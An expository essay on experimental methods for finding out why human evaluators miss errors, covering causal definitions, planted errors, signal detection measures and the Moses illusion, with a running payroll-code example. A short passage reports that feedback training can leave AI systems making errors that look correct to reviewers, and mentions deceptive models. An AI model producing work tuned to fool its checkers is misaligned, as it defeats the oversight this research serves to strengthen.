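# Experimental designs for finding out why an evaluator missed an error

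## What it means to say why an error was missed

An evaluator is a person who checks work before others rely on it, such as a programmer reading a colleague's code, a radiologist going over a scan, or someone judging the answers of an AI system. A miss is an error in the checked work that the evaluator did not report. One possible cause is missing knowledge, where the evaluator lacks a fact or rule she needs to see that the work is wrong. Another is limited reasoning, where she has the facts and attends to the faulty part but does not complete the inference that exposes the error. The third is inattention, where she could have caught the error with what she knew but did not look at the faulty part or did not examine it for that kind of fault.

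Misidentifying why an error was missed leads to the wrong remedy. Reference material helps a person who lacks a fact. Software tools, or a division of the task into smaller pieces, help a person who cannot carry the reasoning through, and a checklist or warning helps a person who was not looking. Braz and Aeberhard (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 participants review code online and found that asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it matched the flaws in the code. The request contained no facts about the flaw, so many of these reviewers must already have known enough to find it, and a training course would have taught them little they needed. In fact-checking, by contrast, providing evidence helped modestly at first. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025),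 in *Human-AI Complementarity*, showed online raters search results and quoted evidence about AI-written sentences, and accuracy on the hardest sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. The gain disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice.

People who supervise AI output they could not have produced themselves have a particular reason to find out why an error was missed, since they cannot redo the work and compare. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such overseers may need evidence, tests or subtasks they can verify. Which of these is worth building depends on why overseers now miss errors.

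### From reading to reporting

*Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025) observed ten experienced reviewers doing 25 reviews from their own work queues. The reviewers combined what they already knew with the code and its documentation to form a mental model of the change, then compared the code with the solution they had expected and the one they considered ideal. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025), which observed 34 reviews, puts more emphasis on what follows comprehension, when the reviewer must still decide whether to accept the change, reject it, comment on it or find out more. An error can therefore get through when the reviewer reads the code, recalls what it should do, works out whether it does that, or decides whether to report a problem.

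In an invented case, an AI system writes payroll code for a company. The code adds up each employee's hours for the week and pays overtime on anything above 40. But the employment contract counts every hour beyond 8 in a day as overtime. One employee works 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 hours. The total is 40, so the code pays no overtime, while the contract requires 6 hours of it, 2 for each of the first three days. A reviewer has approved the code.

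Perhaps she never read the line. The change was long, she spent her time on the tax tables, and the overtime function had a familiar name and layout. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes similar behavior in people judging AI-written answers. They often skimmed or matched keywords when they should have checked analytically, and familiar country names and acronyms could make them think an answer was about the right events.

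She may instead have read the line without knowing the contract. A 40-hour limit is an ordinary rule, so the code would have matched the solution she expected. She would have made the comparison that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues describe, but against the wrong standard, and found no error.

She may also have known the contract and read the line, but failed to see that a weekly sum can miss daily overtime. Five days of 8 hours make 40, so the two limits look like the same rule. Testing a week of five 9-hour days would not have shown her the error, because the code and the contract both pay 5 hours of overtime. The two rules agree on every five-day week in which no day falls short of 8 hours. When a day does fall short, the weekly sum subtracts the missing hours from the overtime worked on other days. The two 5-hour days in the example are each 3 hours short, and those 6 hours cancel the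 6 hours of overtime. In general, when a five-day week totals 40 hours or more, the code underpays by the combined shortfall of the short days. To catch the error, she had to think of trying a week with both long and short days.

The last possibility is that she noticed the error and kept quiet. She may have supposed that the payroll department had agreed to a weekly rule, or she may not have wanted to hold up the release. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues point to earlier research in which fear of judgment and criticism led developers to avoid or put off code reviews. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides error detection in AI oversight into the same two steps, identifying the inadequate behaviour and then deciding whether to override the system. An evaluator's reporting threshold is how sure she must be before she reports an error, which is distinct from how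 well she tells faulty work from sound work. This distinction is central to signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to people overseeing AI. The company's records don't distinguish a reviewer who kept quiet from one who never read the line, so an experiment that ignores the threshold will wrongly attribute her miss to a lack of knowledge, inference or attention.

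### Defining the causes by what would have changed the outcome

Saying why the reviewer missed the error is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. If the cause was missing knowledge, she would have reported the error had she known that the contract counts hours by the day and otherwise reviewed it the same way. If the cause was limited reasoning, she would have reported it with the same facts and the same attention to the line, given more time or a tool that tried uneven weeks for her. If the cause was inattention, she would have reported it with no new knowledge, had something led her to examine that line for that fault.

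An explanation of why an evaluator missed an error is informative only if it specifies a change that someone could make from outside and then observe, such as a change to the evaluator's time or tools. "Had she completed the inference, she would have found the error" is uninformative because it is true of almost any miss.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give this way of speaking a mathematical form. Let x stand for "the reviewer lacked the fact" and y for "she missed the error". The probability of necessity is

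PN = P(y would not have occurred without x, given that x and y both occurred).

Missing knowledge counts as the cause of a missed error only if the reviewer lacked the fact and would have caught the error had she known it. A reviewer who did not know the contract and also never opened the file would have missed the error even if she had known the contract. Finding such joint causes requires an experiment that changes both conditions.

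The definitions are hard to apply in three kinds of case. The first is unused knowledge, where the reviewer learned the daily rule when she joined the company and could state it if asked, but did not think of it while she read. The cause is inattention rather than missing knowledge, because she knew the rule but did not examine the line for that fault. Yet putting the contract on her desk would probably also have led her to catch the error, by reminding her of the rule. "With the fact, she would have caught it" can mean either knowing the fact or having it in mind, and only the first reading separates ignorance from forgetfulness.

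Now suppose that she had never seen the contract, but that the files under review included old payslips showing overtime in 40-hour weeks, from which she could have worked out the daily rule. She would have caught the error if someone had told her the rule, or if she had been given an afternoon with the payslips. Both counterfactuals are true, and it seems arbitrary to insist on one of them. She lacked the rule when she started but had the means to derive it, so either remedy would work and the company can choose the cheaper one. But leaving her to look things up may not be as good as telling her. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people without specialist knowledge researched an AI system's long answers online and became more confident in those answers even when they were wrong.

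The hardest case is when a person's attention goes astray because they don't know what to look for. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, studied this in 62 medical residents at a Dutch hospital. Availability bias is the tendency to favour whatever comes to mind easily. The residents first rated suggested diagnoses for one set of cases, then diagnosed eight new patients. Four of these patients seemed to have a disease from the first set but had a different one. The residents then took a speeded test of which findings go with which disease, and the experimenters split them into halves by how well they knew the findings that tell look-alike diseases apart. On the four misleading cases, the less knowledgeable half wrongly gave the earlier diagnosis 0.97 times on average and the more knowledgeable half 0.35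 times. On the other four, the averages were 0.61 and 0.52, a difference well within chance. Both halves spent about 79 seconds on a misleading case, so longer deliberation does not explain the result.

Mamede and colleagues suggest that the recent case draws physicians' attention to irrelevant findings, and that physicians who know which findings point to the correct diagnosis recognise them and recover from the distraction. This is plausible, but the experiment randomised the misleading exposure and only measured knowledge, so the more knowledgeable residents may have differed in other ways. The increase in errors that the exposure caused among the less knowledgeable half was also of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06).

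A payroll reviewer can go wrong in the same way. She doesn't know that a contract might count overtime by the day, so she checks rounding and holiday rates and only glances at the weekly sum. A recording of her eye movements would suggest inattention, but she would approve the line again even if she were told to study it. With the contract, she would have known where to look. By the definitions, her miss is due to missing knowledge, because inattention requires that she could have caught the error with what she knew. Some cases are less clear. If a reviewer knows the contract but has never learned that weekly sums can hide long days, either a pointer to the line or a lesson on common payroll faults might save her. Mamede and colleagues report the view that knowledge and processing can hardly be separated in the chain of causes. That may be right for an account of where the error ultimately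 began. The counterfactual question is only whether a particular change would have been enough, and the answer can be yes for more than one change.

### One miss and a share of misses

Organisations usually want to know what causes misses across many cases, and published figures disagree. Mamede and colleagues cite an investigation of 100 diagnostic errors that attributed only about 3% to knowledge deficits and the great majority to flawed reasoning. They object that such retrospective studies show what went wrong in the physician's thinking but leave the reason uncertain. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, interprets the literature as showing that biases and knowledge deficits contribute about equally. A hospital that relied on the 3% figure would spend its budget on interventions aimed only at bias, which Sánchez says have had inconsistent benefit.

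An experiment can do better than a retrospective verdict, but working out how many misses a factor caused still requires assumptions. Suppose 100 reviewers check the payroll code without the contract and 80 miss the error. Another 100, assigned at random, have the contract and 40 miss it. The relative reduction in misses is (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.5. Tian and Pearl show that this ratio equals the probability of necessity, here the share of the 80 misses caused by missing knowledge, only under two assumptions. The first is that nothing else distinguishes the two groups, which random assignment ensures apart from chance. The second is monotonicity, which here means that the contract never turns a catch into a miss.

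Without monotonicity, one half is only the lower bound. Since 60 in 100 reviewers catch the error when they have the contract, it could have saved at most 60 of the 80 who missed the error, or three quarters. That would require all 20 who caught the error unaided to miss it with the contract. Help does sometimes harm. Shi and colleagues had an AI model divide questions into subtasks for human raters. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions the model got wrong it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. These comparisons between conditions do not establish cause, and on one dataset the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters were mostly reading its answers. A plain contract is less likely to mislead, but a reviewer working through it clause by clause could run out of time before she reached the overtime line.

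The figure of one half also applies only to reviewers who lacked the fact. Suppose one reviewer in four at a company does not know the daily rule, and those who know it do as well as those who had the contract beside them. Of every 100 reviewers, 20 of the 25 who don't know the rule miss the error, as do 30 of the 75 who know it. Assuming monotonicity, knowing the rule would have prevented 10 of these 50 misses, so missing knowledge accounts for a fifth of the total, even though the code and the error have not changed. The shares for different causes need not add up to 100%, because a miss that either of two changes would have prevented counts towards both.

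The totals give at best a probability for what caused the one reviewer who approved the code to miss the error. If she lacked the rule and monotonicity holds, there is an even chance that seeing the contract would have led her to catch the error, but this can't be tested on her because she can check the code for the first time only once. Courts have faced the same difficulty with illness after exposure to a hazard. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often accepted a more than doubled risk as grounds for legal responsibility, which is a conservative reading of "more probable than not" provided there is no confounding. Additional information about causal relationships can narrow the range of possible probabilities, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to use it when the causal diagram is incomplete. For a single reviewer, useful information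 includes whether she can state the overtime rule when asked and whether she ever opened the file.

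## Planting known errors in the work to be checked

A company reviewing its records can count only the misses that somebody later discovered, and those tend to be errors that did visible damage. Nobody knows how many others remain, but there may be many. *To Err Is Human* (2025) examined the possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper. A study of causes also needs many people to face the same error, but a natural error usually passes one or two reviewers and then goes into use. Experimenters therefore plant errors themselves, so they know where each one is and what a person must know or work out to see it.

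### Making a planted error

Experimenters usually take sound work, change one thing in it, and have experts confirm that the change is an error and the only one. They then run a pilot to see whether the error is too easy or too hard to catch, since an error that everyone or no one catches cannot reveal a difference between groups. They also present the task as ordinary checking, because evaluators who know an error has been planted may search harder than usual.

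Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, made 1,858 faulty experiment plans in this way to test AI models as judges of research. They took each plan from a published machine-learning paper and had a language model choose a methodological flaw and edit the plan to include it. The plans were about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the text. Automated checks rejected edits that would not change how the experiment was run, flaws that a reader could see only by consulting the original paper, and wording that revealed which version had been edited. People with graduate training in machine learning compared a sample of the pairs without knowing which version was the original. They then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real.

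From these rulings, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the planted flaws are valid. Among the sampled items, the figure was 66% for those that three leading models all got wrong and 93% for those that at least two of them got right. Competent judges will "miss" a planted change that is not really an error, so doubtful items are concentrated among the misses, which a study of causes examines. In most of the rejected cases, the validators agreed that the method had changed but not that it had become clearly worse. Similarly, an experimenter might plant the weekly overtime rule in the code of a company whose contract allowed either rule. If a reviewer correctly approved that code, the experiment would record her as ignorant.

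The starting material may also contain faults that the experimenter doesn't know about, and a reviewer who reports one will be wrongly scored as raising a false alarm. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled five collections of long answers, some correct and some flawed, covering medicine, science, mathematics, coding and the constructed language Lojban. For one collection they started with 187 expert solutions and kept 95, discarding some because they contained mistakes or explained too little to verify.

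An inserted error can also fit poorly with the text around it. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), raters examined 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers and judged that 34% did not follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences. A reviewer may catch such an error because the passage reads awkwardly, without knowing the relevant fact. She may also find the fact in a code comment or the documentation, in which case the error no longer tests whether she knew it.

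### Matched errors and an easy control

Planting errors can help show on its own why a reviewer missed one, if the experimenter writes several errors that differ only in what a reviewer needs to catch them. In the payroll code, for example, the contract pays overtime beyond 8 hours a day. One version sets the daily limit at 9 hours. A reviewer must know the contract to be sure this is wrong, but then she only has to compare two numbers. Another version has the right limit but subtracts the hours worked from 8 instead of the reverse, so it pays overtime for the hours an employee falls short. A reviewer can see that error without knowing the contract. To catch the weekly sum, she must know the contract and also think of trying a week with long and short days.

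Suppose 60% of reviewers miss the 9-hour limit and 25% miss the reversed subtraction. The experimenter can attribute the extra 35 percentage points to missing knowledge only if reviewers examined the line equally closely in both versions and the two errors are equally hard to recognise for someone who has the contract in mind. Comparing the miss rates for the weekly sum and the 9-hour limit tests for limited reasoning under similar assumptions. Reviewers who don't know the contract should miss both errors, which reduces the difference in miss rates but cannot create one.

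Errors planted on the same line can still differ in how much they stand out. A 9-hour limit looks odd, and a reviewer might query it without having seen the contract, while a 40-hour week looks ordinary. Reviewers could then miss the weekly sum more often because it didn't attract their attention, and the experimenter would wrongly blame their reasoning.

Omissions are a particularly common reason that some planted errors are harder to see than others. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all deletions of information. Errors that require outside knowledge to detect are often omissions too. If the experimenter compares them with mistakes visible on the page, she will attribute some misses to the evaluator's lack of knowledge when they occurred because the text contained nothing to notice.

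The experimenter can check how well the two errors are matched by giving the same versions to people who certainly know the contract, such as the payroll staff. If they miss the 9-hour limit and the reversed subtraction equally often, the match is probably good. If they miss the 9-hour limit much more often, the errors differ in something besides the knowledge needed to catch them. Each person should see only one version of the line, since a reviewer who has found one fault there will look harder at the next.

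An easy control error tests effort. If the same file contains a function that pays everyone zero and the reviewer approves it, she probably wasn't reading that part with ordinary care, and her other misses are weak evidence about what she knows. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems with errors ranging from subtle to blatant. The strongest found between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors, while two open-weights systems found fewer than 5% even of the blatant ones. Subtle errors alone would have shown that the weak systems did badly, but not that they were failing at the whole task. With human reviewers, the control should come late in the file, because an obvious error near the top makes them more alert. Even then, it tests their effort only at the point where they meet it.

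Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, sorted errors by the expertise needed to see them, but used the AI's own errors instead of planting them. Ten marketing and sales professionals with no background in programming or data science read plain-language accounts of eight AI data analyses. A note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, the three best performers earned a bonus, and everyone first had to restate the AI's method in their own words. The participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws. Most did not object when the AI ignored seasonality in explaining peaks in sales, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales. They seem to have had the relevant knowledge and not used it, but Virk and Liu did not test what they knew.

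Noticing another flaw required no expertise. The AI had been asked for the effect of prices between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, Virk and Liu laid the analyses out in separate steps, and eight of nine participants noticed the equivalent flaw. This suggests that some of the earlier participants had overlooked it in a paragraph of prose. However, chance could easily produce such a difference in groups this small, and the second survey also used different participants and different AI answers.

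Of the 79 flaws the participants identified, 72% involved technical content. Six of the eight example flaws that Virk and Liu list are also technical, so the participants may have found more technical flaws because there were more of them to find, not because business users are good at technical criticism. Working out how often people miss each kind of flaw requires a fixed list of errors, which planting provides.

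### Sensitivity and the reporting threshold

A count of misses says nothing about how readily a reviewer reports problems. For that the experimenter must mix sound items in with the faulty ones and calculate two rates:

H (hit rate) = planted errors reported / planted errors present

F (false-alarm rate) = sound items reported as faulty / sound items present

The miss rate is 1 − H. Signal detection theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for faulty items, and that she reports a problem when the impression exceeds her threshold. If the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, then

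sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. The threshold is zero when it lies midway between them and positive when the reviewer demands more certainty than that.

Two invented reviewers, Ana and Ben, each check 100 faulty files and 100 sound ones, and each misses 40 errors.

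| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 5 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Ben | 60 | 40 | 0.51 | 0 |

Ana tells faulty code from sound code well but reports it only when she is nearly certain. If she moved her threshold to zero, she would miss about 17 errors and raise 17 false alarms. Ben would have to reject about 67 sound files to miss as few errors. Encouraging people to speak up would help Ana, but Ben needs facts, tools or closer attention, and his d′ doesn't show which. The best AI system in Litvak caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not measure false positives, so it is unclear how much of that gap came from better discernment and how much from flagging more.

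Ana's figures have another possible explanation. A reviewer who reported every problem she suspected could produce the same hits and false alarms if she never opened 40 of the faulty files, or lacked the knowledge needed to spot 40 of the errors. The formulas would still make her look cautious. Asking reviewers to rate how suspicious each file seems helps to separate these cases, because only a cautious reviewer will rate the errors she didn't report as more suspicious than sound code.

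The results for clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* are ambiguous in the same way. The clinicians judged an AI model's answers to medical exam questions, most of which the AI had got wrong. A single clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but rejected only 44% of the wrong ones. If a rejection counts as a report, d′ is about 1.3 and c is about 0.8. Under the signal-detection model, a clinician with the same d′ and a neutral threshold would have rejected 74% of the wrong answers. That would make caution the largest cause of the misses, but the AI's arguments may equally have convinced the clinicians completely in some cases and not at all in others. The false-alarm rate is also based on only 62 correct answers.

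An evaluator should score a hit only for naming the planted error. A reviewer who rejects the payroll code over its holiday rates, for example, has missed the overtime error. When Recchia and colleagues compared explanations, they found that the clinician had identified the same problem as the reference expert in only 34% of flawed answers.

### When the AI outperforms the experts

An expert's confirmation is weaker evidence when the AI system is better at the task than the expert. Almost all the models that Recchia and colleagues tested judged the medical answers more accurately than a single clinician. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of two clinicians gave the official answer, and the researchers could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the answer key was wrong, or British and American practice differed. They left those questions out of their results.

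Leaving out items that experts dispute avoids scoring a correct judgement as a miss, but it also removes errors that experts overlook, which anyone overseeing a stronger system most needs to understand. Planting errors partly solves this problem, because the experimenter knows what she changed and can sometimes confirm the effect automatically. For their coding collection, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert bugs into working programs and kept only the programs that then failed the original tests. A failed test proves that the bug exists even if no expert could have found it, but such tests are rarely available in medicine or contract law.

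### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

Medical journals ran some of the largest planting experiments. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names made no significant difference, nor did asking reviewers to sign their reviews. One group did not know it was in a study, and its results did not differ significantly from the rest, which suggests that knowing about the study did not much affect how many weaknesses reviewers commented on.

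Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers received up to three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Between the first and second papers, some reviewers had a day's training or a self-taught package on appraising trials. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the trial's original report, says the trained groups then found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, and the untrained group 2.13. The advantage was no longer apparent six months later. If reviewers missed errors mainly because they didn't know the rules of trial design, the training should have helped them find more, unless it was too short to teach those rules. The trained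 groups' improvement need not reflect new knowledge of those rules either, since the training also covered what editors want from a review.

These papers contained so many errors that a reviewer could reject them after finding a few. Trisha Greenhalgh (2015), in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, recalled reviewing a *BMJ* paper without knowing that the editors had planted eight errors in it. She listed three fatal flaws, said in her covering letter that there were more, and offered to go through the paper again. The editors never asked her to, and the results presumably didn't take the covering letter into account. A reviewer who didn't report an error may therefore have seen it, or may have had no reason to keep looking.

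However, stopping early cannot explain all the misses. Reviewers caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. Fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection reported it, even though they had not found enough to condemn the paper. Planting only one error per document avoids the problem of early stopping but requires many more documents or reviewers.

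### How often the errors occur

*BMJ* reviewers would not normally receive papers as bad as these, and evaluators behave differently when they meet more errors than usual. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The students knew what share of each block of images was cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Misses fell and false alarms rose as the share increased.

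Ana's figures show why this can happen without any change in skill. If she wants as many correct verdicts as possible, and a proportion p of the files are faulty, her best threshold is

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

With half the files faulty, c is 0 and she misses 17% of the errors. With a tenth faulty, c rises to 1.16 and she misses 58%, and with one file in fifty faulty she misses 86%. Her d′ is 1.90 throughout.

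Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling platform. Users got no feedback on two thirds of the images, and 20% of these were cancerous in every condition. They saw the correct answer after labelling each of the other images, of which either 20% or 50% were cancerous, depending on the condition. Users in the 50% condition missed fewer cancers in the images without feedback and raised more false alarms, although the cancer rate in those images was the same. Other users gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. When the researchers rescaled these and averaged them across nine people, the group missed about 9% of cancerous cells in the 20% condition, compared with 28% for simple votes, and its false alarm rate was about 3%. Many of the people who would have voted "no" evidently had some suspicion that the cell was cancerous.

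Errors in real AI output can be much rarer than in either experiment. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions in AI-written clinical summaries. A study that plants an error in every second file will tend to underestimate how often people miss errors at work. It will also misjudge the causes, because misses caused by a high threshold largely disappear, while those caused by missing knowledge or limited reasoning remain. Comparing two groups at the same error rate is safer than quoting either group's miss rate. The better remedy is to plant errors about as often as they occur naturally, which means paying people to check a lot of sound work.

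### Whether planted errors resemble those of AI systems

Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, compared planted and natural bugs in the work of 917 students on an introductory programming course. The students described a task in words and an AI model wrote the code. If the code failed a set of hidden tests, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bugs. If it passed, the model tried to insert a bug, and the student received the first altered version that ran but failed the tests. When a session opened with a planted bug, 90% of the students' next attempts succeeded, compared with 51% for natural bugs. Students who fixed the code by hand changed a median of 4 characters for a planted bug and 24 for a natural one.

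The students could see that the code had failed, so the experiment measured whether they could repair errors, not whether they would notice them. A planted bug also appeared only after the student had described the task well enough to get working code, so Pădurean and colleagues do not treat the gap as a difference in difficulty. Still, the planted and natural bugs differed in kind. A typical planted bug started a carry digit at 1 instead of 0, while natural ones often came from a misunderstanding of the task. A reviewer can catch the wrong digit by reading closely, but she has to know what the program is for to catch the misunderstanding. Experiments that plant small slips may therefore overstate the role of inattention, and understate the role of missing knowledge, in missed errors in real AI code.

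*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two further reasons to expect planted errors to differ from those AI systems make. AI systems may make "alien mistakes", which people doing the same task would not make and an experimenter might not think to plant. Training on human feedback also rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that remain are disproportionately ones that reviewers tend to miss. Recchia and colleagues tried to approximate such errors by asking experts to write science errors that would fool a non-expert with time to search the internet, but they accept that a deceptive model's errors might be distributed differently.

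An experimenter can also use an error that an AI system actually made. Experts confirm the error and correct it, then one group of evaluators checks the flawed version and another checks the corrected one. This keeps the error natural and provides a correct version for measuring false alarms. However, the experimenter can no longer choose what knowledge or how many steps finding the error requires, and can use only errors that somebody has already caught.

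## Testing whether the evaluator knew the relevant fact

Suppose a reviewer approves the payroll code, which totals overtime by the week, and a separate test shows that she knows the contract counts it by the day. The test rules out missing knowledge as the cause of her miss only if she already knew the rule when she read the code, the test measured the kind of knowledge the check required, and she lacked no other fact she needed. For example, she might have known the contract but not that this function handles employees covered by it.

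Passing the test rules out, at most, ignorance of the fact. The evaluator may still have missed the error through inattention or limited reasoning, or noticed it but had a high threshold for reporting. Failing the test is weaker evidence that ignorance caused the miss, since an evaluator who can't state the rule may also have skipped the line.

### Knowing a fact without using it

Most people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", including people who know that it was Noah. This is called the Moses illusion, and it is a clear case of people failing to use what they know. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that Erickson and Mattson told participants some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Participants still answered four such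 questions as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, even though they had the relevant knowledge.

Erickson and Mattson then turned the questions into true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark". The error rate fell to 26.5%. Participants presumably knew the Bible no better than before, so the form of the task must have caused many of the original misses. However, the study does not isolate the effect of the name's position, because the presentation also changed. According to a table of early experiments in Büttner (2002), *Moses and the Ark*, the questions appeared on a screen for five seconds each, while the statements came in a printed booklet.

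The illusion disappeared when Erickson and Mattson used Nixon as the wrong name, so participants must have been reading the name. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, propose that people stop comparing a question with memory once the overlap is good enough. People therefore often miss the error when the name is Moses, a biblical figure like Noah, but notice it when the name is a modern politician's. Missing the error in this way counts as inattention, because participants read the name but did not examine it closely enough.

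Detection also depends on the reporting threshold. In one experiment, Kamas and colleagues printed the critical name in capitals in half the questions, and analysed only the questions for which participants could supply the right name in a later test. Capitals raised detection of the distorted questions from 53% to 66%, but also raised rejection of the sound questions from 4% to 6%. Participants had become slightly more sensitive and had lowered their threshold. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, found that people who fell for the illusion were less confident in those answers than in their answers to sound questions. Some people who seem not to use what they know may therefore feel a doubt too weak to report, which ratings of suspicion would help to reveal.

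A reviewer who knows a rule may still miss an error for lack of effort. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this explanation by paying for accuracy. In two experiments, 613 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and every question included an option for saying it had no answer. One group gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so a student could earn up to 12 euros. A second group gained or lost 15 cents per question, and a third was unpaid. Out of 20 distorted questions, the unpaid students fell for an average of 8.92 and the best-paid students for 7.78. Payment did not significantly increase the number of correct answers. The paid students mainly chose "don't know" more often, which carried no penalty. Lack of effort thus explains little of the illusion, at least when students can earn no more than 12 euros.

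Expertise helps more, but experts still miss some errors in their own field. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, had graduate students in biology and history look for errors while answering questions from both fields. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were actually searching for gold. Because both groups answered questions from both fields, it is hard to attribute the results to one group being more careful or one set of questions being easier. The students were less susceptible in their own field, but they still overlooked some errors there, even when the errors were in bold and underlined. Speckmann and Unkelbach, who study the illusion, mistakenly swap Noah and Moses in the published explanation of their own knowledge test.

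### Testing before or after the check

Testing the reviewer's knowledge before she sees the code can give her a hint. If the experimenter first asks how the contract counts overtime, she will probably look for the overtime function and may catch an error she would otherwise have missed. The hint may matter less when people already expect errors. Kamas and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants studied the relevant facts before answering distorted questions. They answered faster and knew more of the answers, but detected no more of the distortions. Those participants knew that some questions would be faulty, so a reminder would help them less than it would help an unsuspecting reviewer. An experimenter can weaken the hint by hiding the overtime question among thirty others about the company. Asking it weeks earlier can also help, but the reviewer may learn or forget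 the rule in the meantime.

Testing the evaluator afterwards avoids giving her a hint, but what she knows can change while she is checking the file. She may learn the daily rule from a comment further down, and the experimenter will then wrongly conclude that she knew it all along. Feedback can have a similar effect. In the experiments by Kamas and colleagues, the correct response appeared on the screen after every answer. Someone who had just answered "two" to the Moses question saw that it had no answer, which gave her a reason to search her memory for the right name before she was asked for it in the knowledge test.

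Reviewing a text that contains an error can also damage the evaluator's knowledge of the relevant fact. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who failed to detect an error became more likely to repeat it when answering later general-knowledge questions, and that prior knowledge did not protect them. A participant who knew about Noah may therefore write "Moses" on the later test. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that she never knew the answer, and would not count her miss as a failure to use what she knew. Bottoms and colleagues conclude that typical analyses probably underestimate the illusion. Similarly, a reviewer who has just approved an incorrect 40-hour limit may later give 40 hours as the contract's rule.

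Beucler and colleagues left out the knowledge test partly for this reason. They chose questions whose facts an average of 83.4% of people in an earlier study could supply. This avoids contamination, but a group average cannot show whether the particular person who missed an error knew the fact.

When an experimenter tests the same people's knowledge, comparing error rates with and without the items they failed on that test shows how much the result depends on it. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 people Moses-type questions online, then asked them directly for each relevant fact, as in "Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?". Participants answered 73.2% of these correctly. They had missed the error in 54% of the distorted questions overall, and in 52% of those whose facts they could supply. Missing knowledge could explain most of these misses only if the test were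 badly wrong.

### Recognising, recalling and applying

A test can overstate a reviewer's knowledge by making the fact easier to find than it was during the check. If the experimenter asks whether the contract counts overtime by the day or by the week, a reviewer who doesn't know will guess right half the time. She also learns from the question that a daily rule is possible. An open question, such as "How does the contract define overtime?", avoids both problems but can be too strict. A reviewer may be unable to state the rule but still recognise that a weekly limit is wrong, which would have been enough to catch the error.

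The experimenter can also ask the reviewer to apply the rule by working out the overtime for a week of 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 hours. If she answers 6, she knows the rule and can apply it to a given case. If she states the rule correctly but answers zero, limited reasoning becomes a likely explanation for the miss. However, the question supplies the uneven week, and thinking of one was the hardest step in catching the error. A reviewer who passes may still have been unable to find the error alone, so passing does not show that she was inattentive.

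In the availability-bias experiment, the Dutch residents who knew less more often repeated a recently seen diagnosis where it was wrong. Measuring their knowledge separately from their reasoning required a carefully designed test. Mamede and colleagues showed them the name of a disease and then 24 findings one at a time, half of them unrelated to it. The residents had at most two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to the disease. That left little time to work out an answer, so the test mostly measured associations they had already stored. The score counted only the findings that distinguish the disease from its usual alternatives.

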